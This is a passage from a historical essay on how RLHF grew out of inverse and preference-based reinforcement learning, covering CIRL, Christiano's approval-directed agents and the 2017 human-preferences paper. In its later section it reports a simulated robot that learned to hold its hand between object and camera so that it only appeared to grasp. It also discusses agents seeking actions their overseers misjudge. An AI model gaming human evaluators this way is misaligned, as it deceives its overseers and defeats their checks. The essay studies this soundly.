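Because w has length at most 1, v has length at most 1/t, so the largest margin t corresponds to the shortest v. The task is to find the shortest weight vector v that keeps every gap at 1 or more, which is APRIL's problem without the slack terms. The only other difference is that the expert's trajectory is the better item in every comparison.

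The driving example from Abbeel and Ng's method gives the same weights either way, up to scale. The expert had totals of 8 for right-lane driving and 0 for collisions, and the first policy had 3 and 1. The smallest weights that give the expert a lead of 1 are 0.19 and −0.04. Rescaled to length 1, they become 0.98 and −0.20, which are the weights Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds.

In this kind of IRL, a demonstration provides a set of comparisons in which the expert beats every attempt by the learner. After three attempts, the expert is ranked above all three, whereas a human judge in PbRL might have ranked the second attempt above the first and third. IRL needs no human judgement for each comparison, as PbRL does, but its comparisons contain no direct information about which of the learner's attempts was better. They also assume that the expert is always better than the learner. If the learner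 drives better than the expert, IRL still ranks the expert higher and changes the reward to fit, while a human judge could prefer the learner.

The derivation applies to IRL methods that maximise a margin, but not to maximum entropy IRL, which is linked to comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model.

Akrour and colleagues list three differences between IRL and PbRL. IRL starts from an optimal trajectory that a human provides, while PbRL receives small pieces of information about the learner's own trajectories. IRL uses a model of the environment to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, while their method searches directly for better policies. IRL also relies on informative features that a designer has chosen, such as whether a car has hit a pedestrian, while their robots had only raw sensor readings.

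Of the three differences between IRL and PbRL, only what the human provides is essential. The other two reflect the circumstances of swarm robots, which have neither a good simulator nor a designer who knows what to measure. RLHF uses comparisons and has no hand-picked features, like PbRL, but it improves its policy by reinforcement learning, as IRL does.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also compared PbRL with IRL in the same year. They write that PbRL "follows a similar goal" to IRL but makes weaker assumptions. The learner does not need to observe an optimal policy, because it can learn from comparisons between actions or trajectories, even if none of them is good. It also does not need to learn a reward, provided that it ends up with a policy that fits the data.

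Of the two founding groups of PbRL, the one around Akrour always learned a score for behaviour, so it could present its work as related to IRL but using a different source of data. Fürnkranz and colleagues treated the reward as optional, but they also planned on "lifting inverse reinforcement learning" to a preference-based form.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also considered annotated chess games as a source of real human judgements. Chess databases contain many thousands of games in which commentators have marked moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and positions with symbols that show which side is better and roughly how decisively. These marks have an order but no numerical values. The researchers were still working on how to use them, because their algorithm generated its own comparisons by simulation and could not yet learn from a fixed archive.

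### Short clips and a target policy

Whole trajectories are hard to judge because a long run may contain both good and bad stretches. Akrour and colleagues had noted in 2011 that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of what she sees. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used shorter trajectories. The expert sees two that start from the same state and chooses the better one. In a bicycle-balancing task with episodes of 30,000 steps, each clip lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. In most of the other tasks, ten steps were enough.

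Starting both clips from the same state makes the comparison fairer, because neither clip benefits from an easier situation. It also requires the learner to put the system into any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real robot.

Wilson and colleagues did not learn a reward. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like what that policy would have done. To measure the likeness, they added up the distances between the two sets of states and actions, step by step. If clip A is closer to the target than clip B by an amount f, the probability that the expert chooses A is

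P(A preferred to B) = Φ(f / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and σ reflects how noisy the expert's judgement is. Statisticians call this a probit model. With σ equal to 1, a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.84, and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. The curve has much the same S-shape as Bradley and Terry's, and like theirs it came from elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues took it from earlier work on preference learning that had no connection with IRL.

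Their algorithm keeps a large sample of policies that could be the target, given the answers so far. They tried two ways of using the sample to choose questions. The first was to draw two policies from it and ask about a state in which they would behave very differently. The second was to estimate how much each possible question would change the estimate of the target, and ask the one with the largest expected effect. On mountain car, it took more than 500 random questions to match the result of 50 chosen for their expected effect. Careful selection made little difference on the bicycle task. It also made little difference on a swinging two-link robot, because 25 random questions were already enough there.

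These numbers are encouraging, but a program answered the questions. It chose between clips by comparing them with a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand, using the same distance measure that the learner assumed. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a target from such answers, but not that people judge clips by their distance from an ideal performance.

The target policy also limits what the learner can achieve. If a clip reaches the goal by an unexpected and better route, it is far from the target, so the model predicts that the expert will reject it. A reward could give the learner credit for that route. Wilson and colleagues collected data much like those of later RLHF but learned something closer to imitation. Christiano and colleagues also used short clips but fitted a reward to them.

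Akrour returned to unreliable experts in *Programming by Feedback* (2014), written with Marc Schoenauer, Jean-Christophe Souplet and Michèle Sebag. This is the other paper whose basic approach Christiano and colleagues followed. The algorithm estimates a utility from a user's comparisons, allowing for the user's limited competence, and a separate search looks for the solution with the highest estimated utility. The title presents the method as a new way to program a computer, in which the user only says which of two proposed solutions she prefers, instead of writing instructions or giving demonstrations.

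### Methods between the two fields

By this time, other researchers were combining parts of IRL and PbRL, and the names of their methods did not reliably indicate what people had to provide. Hiroaki Sugiyama, Toyomi Meguro and Yasuhiro Minami (2012), for example, worked on dialogue systems, for which a good reward is hard to write. Their data were recorded conversations with ratings, some good and some bad. Ordinary IRL would have treated even the bad conversations as examples to imitate, so they turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and inferred a reward from those. They called this "preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning". It was in effect the preference-based form of IRL that Fürnkranz and colleagues were planning in the same year.

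In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Layla El Asri and colleagues kept the ratings as numbers. An expert gives each trajectory an overall score, and the algorithm uses regression (fitting a formula to numerical data) to find a reward whose sum along each trajectory comes close to its score. The trajectories can come from any policy, so a company could have an expert score the logs of a system already in use. The method does not require demonstrations, which were the most distinctive feature of IRL in its first decade.

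Christian Daniel and colleagues (2014) made the scoring interactive in *Active Reward Learning*. As a robot practised grasping objects, the learner chose which attempts a human would rate, and a learned reward model evaluated the others. Like RLHF, the method alternated between improving a policy and improving a reward model, but the human gave ratings instead of comparisons.

In *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Christian Wirth, Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Neumann (2016) learned policies from comparisons of trajectories without a model of the environment, which most earlier PbRL methods for continuous control needed. Their method estimated a reward from the comparisons and passed it to a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One of the two versions they tested estimated the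 reward with a technique adapted from IRL. InstructGPT's KL penalty uses the same measure, but such limits were already common in reinforcement learning, so the resemblance does not prove that RLHF took its penalty from PbRL.

People can also supply the reward directly. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent and sends it positive or negative signals. An algorithm learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal. It does not add up future signals, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences. Human trainers had taught a TAMER agent to play Tetris before the first PbRL papers appeared. TAMER uses neither demonstrations nor comparisons and is best seen as a separate source of the idea that a machine can learn a model of human approval.

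| Work | What people provide | What the algorithm learns | Name the researchers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | positive and negative signals | a predictor of the signals | shaping by human reinforcement |
| Sugiyama and colleagues | ratings, converted into pairs | a reward | inverse reinforcement learning |
| El Asri and colleagues | a score for each trajectory | a reward | inverse reinforcement learning |
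| Daniel and colleagues | ratings of selected attempts | a reward | reward learning |
| Wirth and colleagues | comparisons of trajectories | a reward | preference-based reinforcement learning |

Sugiyama and El Asri used "inverse" for any method that infers a reward from human data, and in that sense RLHF is a form of IRL. The narrower definition requires demonstrations by an agent that acts well, which excludes both their methods and RLHF's reward learning. Wirth and his co-authors named their method after the comparisons, although it also inferred a reward. A historian who relies on titles could therefore trace two very similar methods to different ancestors.

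The labels "preference-based RL" and "inverse RL" have never fully separated or merged. In 2017, Akrour and Fürnkranz, from the two groups that had founded preference-based RL, surveyed the field with Wirth and Neumann. By then, learning a reward from comparisons was one of its standard approaches. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses both names.

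## 2014 to 2016: how alignment researchers came to reward learning

Most researchers who combined rankings with demonstrations wanted to make robots and dialogue systems easier to train. In the same years, another group became interested in learned rewards because they worried about AI alignment, the problem of getting a powerful machine to pursue the goals people intend. They read about and discussed an older method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and Stuart Russell was its leading advocate among them.

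### Russell's case for learning human objectives

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, attributed the danger from AI to incomplete objectives. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, optimising it will often push the other variables to extreme values. For example, a driverless taxi that only minimises journey time will accelerate and brake as hard as the car allows. Russell compared such cases to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

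Russell's remedy was to have machines learn the objective. In the spring of 2015, an interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* asked him what he meant by AI that was "provably aligned" with human values. In an essay for the website Edge that year, Russell suggested a form of IRL as one way to achieve this alignment. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable. The robot learns what it should do to help, without coming to want either drink itself.

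In a set of slides, Russell summarised the programme in three ideas: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. This was a much more ambitious goal than Ng and Russell had for IRL in 2000. People who now describe IRL as a programme for learning human values are describing Russell's version from these years.

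### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Russell's group at Berkeley formalized the proposal in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper identified two flaws in the plan to run IRL on a person and give the robot the learned reward. First, the robot would adopt the person's reward as its own, so a robot that learned from a coffee drinker would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize the person's reward. Second, IRL assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try.

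Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot that allows for such behaviour. It starts with a random draw of the state of the world and a parameter θ, which determines the reward. Only the human observes θ, though both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the current state s, the human chooses an action a_H and the robot an action a_R, and each sees what the other has done. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, so it has to infer θ from the human's actions.

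Because the human and the robot share the payoff, both gain when the robot learns the human's goal, even though no rule requires teaching or learning. The human therefore has an incentive to behave informatively, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" to this incentive.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with a human and a robot who make office supplies. θ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much she values paperclips relative to staples, and the reward for p paperclips and q staples is

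R = θp + (1 − θ)q

The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. An expert who considers only her own turn makes two staples. If the robot assumes she is such an expert, it infers θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

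| Human makes | Reward from her items | Robot makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, she does better making one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignores the robot makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The example shows that the best demonstration for an IRL learner may violate the assumption IRL uses to interpret it. But the effect is small here. If all values of θ are equally likely, teaching changes her choice in about 11% of cases and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3.

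Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human and robot can play such a game optimally even if the robot remembers only the current state and its probability distribution over θ. This reduces the search for the best pair of policies to a problem with a single decision maker who cannot see the whole state. Such problems are still difficult, and the reduction also assumes that the human and robot have agreed in advance how each will act, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

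### The experiment with teachers and experts

The paper's experiment used a robot on a two-dimensional grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each run, a human steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and navigated on its own. The robot estimated the reward with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy IRL. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each tied to a location on the map.

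Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration. The expert collected as much reward as possible along the way. The teacher chose the trajectory τ with the highest value of

(reward along τ) − η × (distance between τ's features and the target features)²

The target features are the feature totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true reward, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives to communicating relative to collecting reward. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher instead visited both high-reward areas.

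The researchers tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen rewards for each number of features. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward. The robot had lower regret after the teacher's demonstrations, and its estimated reward was closer to the true one by two other measures (p < 0.0001 on all three).

A second test varied how skilled the robot assumed the human to be. A robot that assumed she acted at random learned nothing from her. If it assumed she was nearly perfect, many different rewards led to the same predicted route, so she couldn't signal which reward was hers. The human did best with a robot that expected a moderate number of mistakes.

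The "human" in the experiment was an algorithm that was given the true reward and the robot's method of interpreting demonstrations. The result therefore supports the mathematical claim that teaching can beat expert performance, but it doesn't show that people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that experienced users will. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later reported solutions for larger games, including a cooking task in which CIRL earned more reward than standard IRL, but described the work as "still far" from the complexity of the real world.

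The 2016 paper's bibliography is good evidence of what this group was reading. It lists Russell's 1998 paper and papers by Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, Ramachandran and Amir, and Ziebart and colleagues, along with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. It includes none of the papers by Akrour, Fürnkranz or their colleagues that founded preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL).

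### Christiano on human error

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, was then a PhD student in computer science at Berkeley who took IRL seriously as a route to alignment. In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he considered a plan to observe what a user says and does, infer her preferences, and act on them. He found it "particularly promising", partly because researchers could start building such systems at once, but thought it rested on an optimistic assumption.

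To isolate the assumption, Christiano supposed that we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem and believed that researchers had made very little headway on it.

Behaviour reflects both a person's goals and her mistakes. A woman who goes to the café on seven mornings out of ten and to the library on the other three may always want the café but sometimes absent-mindedly take the wrong road. Or she may like variety and make no mistakes. Both accounts can fit her record perfectly, but a helpful machine should take her to the café every day only if the first is true. The table also contains her answers to questions, but people misreport their motives, so the machine needs a theory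 of which answers to believe.

Christiano's problem is deeper than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Observations in new circumstances can reduce that ambiguity, but Christiano's problem remains even after an observer has seen the woman in every possible circumstance.

Machine learning also can't solve this problem in the usual way, by choosing whichever model predicts best. A perfect prediction of the woman's behaviour includes her mistakes, so a machine that acts on it can only imitate her. To do better than her, an IRL system needs a model of human error to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers had used simple error models, such as the rule that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano thought that this could work for driving from one place to another but probably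 not for designing a city or running a company.

The objection also applies to CIRL. CIRL drops the assumption that the human acts efficiently in isolation, but the robot still needs a rule connecting her actions to θ, and a wrong rule will give it wrong beliefs about what she wants. In another set of slides, Russell lists human irrationality, inconsistency and weakness of will among the "obvious difficulties". He takes hope from the vast amount of evidence about human behaviour and attitudes, but if Christiano is right, more evidence of the same kind is not enough.

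### How much of human values a machine must learn

Christiano also questioned whether a machine had to learn everything a person values. In the 2015 Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he distinguished two aims that people often described in the same words. An ambitious learner would know a person's preferences about the very long term well enough to keep pursuing them after her death. A narrow learner would understand that she wants to make an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without creating new ones.

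He had the impression that researchers interested in AI safety mostly thought about the ambitious aim, while those with practical interests thought about the narrow one. The ambitious aim requires answering questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare with that of others. The apparent weakness of the narrow aim is that a very capable machine could make far better plans than any human, but would never use that ability if it only helped with familiar errands.

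Christiano argued that narrow value learning might still accomplish a lot. A person's narrower goals include staying in control of the machines she uses and better understanding what she wants. A machine that served those goals well could acquire resources for her and leave the deeper questions to her own deliberation. He admitted that researchers did not yet understand how far this would work. The distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning matters for the history of RLHF because a method can continue the narrow project without the ambitious one.

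### From inferring goals to predicting approval

In 2014, before he published his criticism of goal inference, Christiano proposed another design, "approval-directed" agents, which he explained with an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano contrasted this with the usual approach of formulating a utility function and building an agent to maximise it.

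Arthur does not need a theory of Hugh's ultimate goals. In one version of the proposal, Hugh rates some actions, and Arthur learns from these examples to predict his ratings of others. Predicted ratings are easy to compare with the ones Hugh actually gives, whereas nobody can check an inferred goal against a person's "real" goal, so a more accurate model is again a better one. Learning from ratings also lets Arthur outperform Hugh at tasks where judging is easier than doing.

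However, the agent's choices then depend on the human's judgement, including its errors. Christiano pointed out that an approval-directed agent playing chess would choose moves that Hugh, its human overseer, thinks are good, which may not be good moves. Hugh might also rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that maximises his approval might find and take such actions. Human error was therefore still a problem, but in the person's evaluations instead of their behaviour.

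The ratings also have to reflect how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. Suppose that Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives, even though a collapse would be much worse than a delay.

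### Making human judgement affordable

Training a system on human evaluations is expensive. Christiano took up this problem in *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, using the example of a program that answers questions. The common approach was to train the program to imitate answers collected from people. A program trained this way cannot learn to give a clear but mechanical answer that no human would write, or to admit ignorance when a human would know the answer. Rating the program's own answers avoids this, but people have to rate new answers every time the program changes.

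He proposed to solve this by training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and, in parallel, using it to train the program. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should produce absolute scores or compare answers. Comparisons would let people become stricter as the program improved, whereas scores would need constant adjustment. He also suggested asking people only about the most informative cases.

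This nearly describes RLHF, and it resembles the loop that Akrour and colleagues had used since 2011. But Christiano related his proposal to semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data, and to active learning, in which the algorithm selects which examples to have labelled. He did not mention PbRL, so the resemblance alone cannot show that he got the idea from there, although the 2017 paper credits Akrour's work.

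In 2016 Christiano named the reinforcement learning version of the problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent has to do well on all its episodes but sees the reward for only a small share of them, so it must learn to predict the rest. A phone is the example in Kumar's *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funded both Christiano's research and work on CIRL. If the phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call and has never done anything similar, it sends that decision to a human evaluator, whose verdict guides later ones. For decisions too complex for a human to judge, Christiano wanted less capable AI systems to help with the evaluation.

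These plans used ordinary reinforcement learning as the optimiser. In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advised safety researchers to assume that they could train systems on tasks for which they could give feedback on performance, and to rely on little else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought related concerns to a wider audience in machine learning. Its five research problems included objectives that require too many resources to evaluate often. Dario Amodei and Christiano helped write both this paper and the 2017 paper.

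In January 2017, a few months before the paper on human preferences appeared, Christiano still considered IRL an option. His slides *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) presented a plan for building aligned systems in stages, starting with an expert training a weak agent. He listed imitation learning, expert feedback and IRL as interchangeable options for this first step.

### Christiano's recollection

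In a 2023 account of why he had worked on RLHF, Christiano wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible strategies for alignment were to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to produce highly rated actions. He contrasted this with other approaches, such as trying to specify the human utility function formally. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and so had no interest in the deeper problems it might raise. He worked on RLHF partly to make research on those problems possible. At OpenAI he considered simulating the human feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people from the start.

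He mentions neither IRL nor PbRL in the recollection. His remark about utility functions is not a judgement on IRL, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of requiring someone to specify it formally. The omission does not prove that IRL had no influence, because he was answering critics who thought RLHF had done harm, and he had no particular reason to list his sources. His essays from 2015 are better evidence. In them, he works out what was wrong with inferring values from behaviour while developing a method based on evaluation.

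RLHF therefore has a real connection to IRL in its aims, but not in its method. Its first deep learning version came out of a discussion about alignment in which IRL was the best-known proposal, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the result as a step towards safe systems "capable of learning human-centric goals". But Christiano's plan of predicting evaluations did not need demonstrations or a model of how a goal produces behaviour, and the closest existing algorithms were in the PbRL literature, which the CIRL paper had not cited.

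## 2017: what the first deep learning paper took from each line

In June 2017, Christiano and five co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their algorithm learns a reward from people's comparisons and trains an agent on that reward. Akrour's group had used the same loop since 2011, but on small problems and with a programmed rule making the comparisons instead of a person. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use it with people and deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network.

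The main obstacle was the cost of paying people to judge all of an agent's experience, since deep reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of it to master a task. The researchers estimated that they had to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

### Three processes that run at once

The system has two neural networks: a policy, which chooses actions, and a reward model, which gives a number to each observation and action. Three processes keep them up to date:

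1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's comparisons.

The processes run asynchronously. While a person compares two clips, the policy keeps training with the latest version of the reward model.

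Each clip lasts 1 to 2 seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards the pair if the person chooses "can't tell". Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to judge a pair.

The researchers also removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score in the Atari games because a network could have learned to read it. They kept episodes running after a robot fell over, because ending them early would have revealed that falling matters.

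### From a person's choice to a reward

The algorithm predicts a choice by adding up the predicted rewards over each clip and putting the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. If clip A's rewards add up to 2 and clip B's to 1, the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71.

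Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The random-response term barely changes this penalty for close calls but greatly reduces it for apparent mistakes. Suppose the model scores one clip 6 points higher than the other and a contractor presses the wrong key. Without the term, that choice has a probability of 0.0025 and the penalty is 6.0. With the term, the probability is 0.052 and the penalty is 2.95. The penalty for one comparison can never exceed 3.0, however wide the gap, so a single mistake cannot distort the rewards very much.

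The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used the average of their outputs as the reward. They also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. For example, it would favor a pair where the models put the probability that the person prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 over a pair where all three put it at 0.5, even though the person's answer is equally hard to predict in both cases.

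Christiano and colleagues call this rule "a crude approximation", and in some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. They would have preferred to estimate how valuable each answer would be. They cite Akrour and colleagues, whose APRIL method chose questions in a more complex way, by working out what the robot would learn from each possible answer.

### Training on a reward that keeps changing

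The reward model changes as comparisons arrive, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises the expected reward. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) as evidence that policy gradients can cope with a changing reward. Ho and Ermon's method came out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), so the citation is a rare technical link between the 2017 algorithm and that field.

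The changing reward also affects exploration. An agent that has settled on one behaviour may never try the actions that a later version of the reward favours. The researchers therefore adjusted TRPO's bonus for varied actions, but otherwise used settings that had worked for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, so that the researchers could hide it from the agent and use it to measure the agent's performance. They compared agents trained on people's choices between clips with agents trained on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with more true reward, and with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

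On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. People's answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked considerably better.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more uneven. Human feedback usually did about as well as the program's answers or slightly worse. In Q*bert, agents trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained by people did better than those trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from, but the contractors also favoured clips in which it only came closer to passing one.

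Each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They saw diminishing returns in reducing feedback further because the two costs were already comparable.

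Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The contractors also followed written instructions. For the one-legged robot Hopper, they were told to favour movement to the right and use height as a tie-breaker. For Ant, they were told to put standing upright first, and the researchers attribute the advantage of human feedback on that task to this instruction. The contractors were therefore largely passing on goals that the researchers had already put into words. The experiments show that comparisons can communicate such a goal with little human effort, which is a much more modest result than discovering what people value.

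With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents on the robotics tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. One of the paper's three reviewers for the NIPS machine learning conference found this result "highly unexpected" and the explanation unsatisfying. The conference version also mentions the scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions as possible causes.

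Another reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks. The experiments measured only the agent's performance, so they did not show how close the match was. Abbeel and Ng's IRL algorithm had the same limitation, since its driver could perform well even if the algorithm had not found the right reward.

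### Teaching a backflip

The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. They taught Hopper to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI adds that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant". It took 800 comparisons to teach a robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

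For these tasks, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and had to judge success by watching the result. But the backflip is a good example of why to use comparisons over demonstrations, because a person can recognise a good flip by a one-legged robot without being able to demonstrate one. An IRL researcher would have had no expert to record.

Learning from human judgements could reward behaviour that only looked right. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Christiano had foreseen this kind of failure in his writing on approval-directed agents. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

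### What happened without fresh feedback

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, with a program answering the questions. The clearest failures came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain how an agent can learn strange behaviour after human feedback stops. The agent keeps exploring and reaches situations that nobody has judged, so the reward model has to estimate their reward without feedback on them. When the estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations. If feedback continues, a person can see the strange behaviour and mark it down.

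In IRL, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm automatically ranks the expert above every new policy. If the learner discovered endless rallies, the next reward would again favour the expert's play, provided the features could distinguish the two. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no such rule, so a person has to judge the new behaviour. The 2017 method therefore needed ongoing human feedback, which had been characteristic of preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) from the start.

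The researchers also tested the form of the feedback. On the robotics tasks, the reward model performed much worse when it learned from comparisons of single frames than from the same number of comparisons of clips. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they needed rose in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers used the shortest clips in that range. Wilson and colleagues had shown that short clips worked, but only with a program as the judge.

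The researchers also tried training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of comparisons. An exact total contains more information than a choice between two clips, but comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale and are therefore hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. They used comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

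### Where the parts came from

Christiano and colleagues were unusually explicit about what they owed to others, so most of the algorithm's parts have a documented source.

| Part of the 2017 method | Work credited | What was different in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The basic approach of learning a reward from comparisons and optimising it | Akrour and colleagues (2012), and Akrour's 2014 paper | neural networks, short clips and far larger tasks |
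| Asking people to compare short clips | Wilson and colleagues | clips start from different states, and real people answer |
| Choosing questions by the reward model's uncertainty | Daniel and colleagues | uncertainty measured by disagreement within an ensemble |
| Model of human choice | Bradley and Terry, Luce and Shepard | an added 10% chance of a random answer |
| Policy gradients for a changing reward | Ho and Ermon | the reward comes from comparisons instead of demonstrations |

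The first two rows describe the core of the method, and both point to PbRL. The 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour's group used comparisons of whole trajectories and assumed a reward that was linear in a set of features. Christiano and colleagues switched to short clips, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They needed the extra comparisons because a neural network learning from video game pixels has far more to learn than a linear model with a handful of weights.

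Daniel and colleagues learned a reward from ratings instead of comparisons, so their work is harder to place. The human choice model came from neither line.

The 2017 paper may also draw on IRL through work it cites under other headings. Its list of earlier work on "human ratings or rankings" includes a paper by Sugiyama and one by El Asri, both with "inverse reinforcement learning" in their titles. Two of El Asri's co-authors, Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, also read drafts of the 2017 paper. But the list includes these two papers because their methods learn from ratings, and they connect RLHF to IRL only in the broad sense of IRL.

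RLHF is also linked to IRL indirectly, through its acknowledged predecessor, Akrour's 2012 paper. That paper cites Ng and Russell as well as Abbeel and Ng, and compares its own method with IRL at length.

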